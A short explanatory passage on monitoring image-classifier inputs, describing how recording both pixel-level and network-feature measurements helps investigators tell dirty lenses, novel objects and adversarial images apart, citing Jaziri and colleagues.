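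When a monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to find the cause. A dirty lens needs cleaning, a new kind of object may require new training images, and an attack may mean blocking whoever sent the pictures. A single score often can't distinguish these cases, so recording several measurements, from both the pixels and the network's features, helps an investigator find the cause. Jaziri and colleagues explain that both sources are useful because an adversarial image looks almost unchanged in its pixels but produces very different values inside the network, while a few black pixels are obvious in the image but may hardly affect the network.
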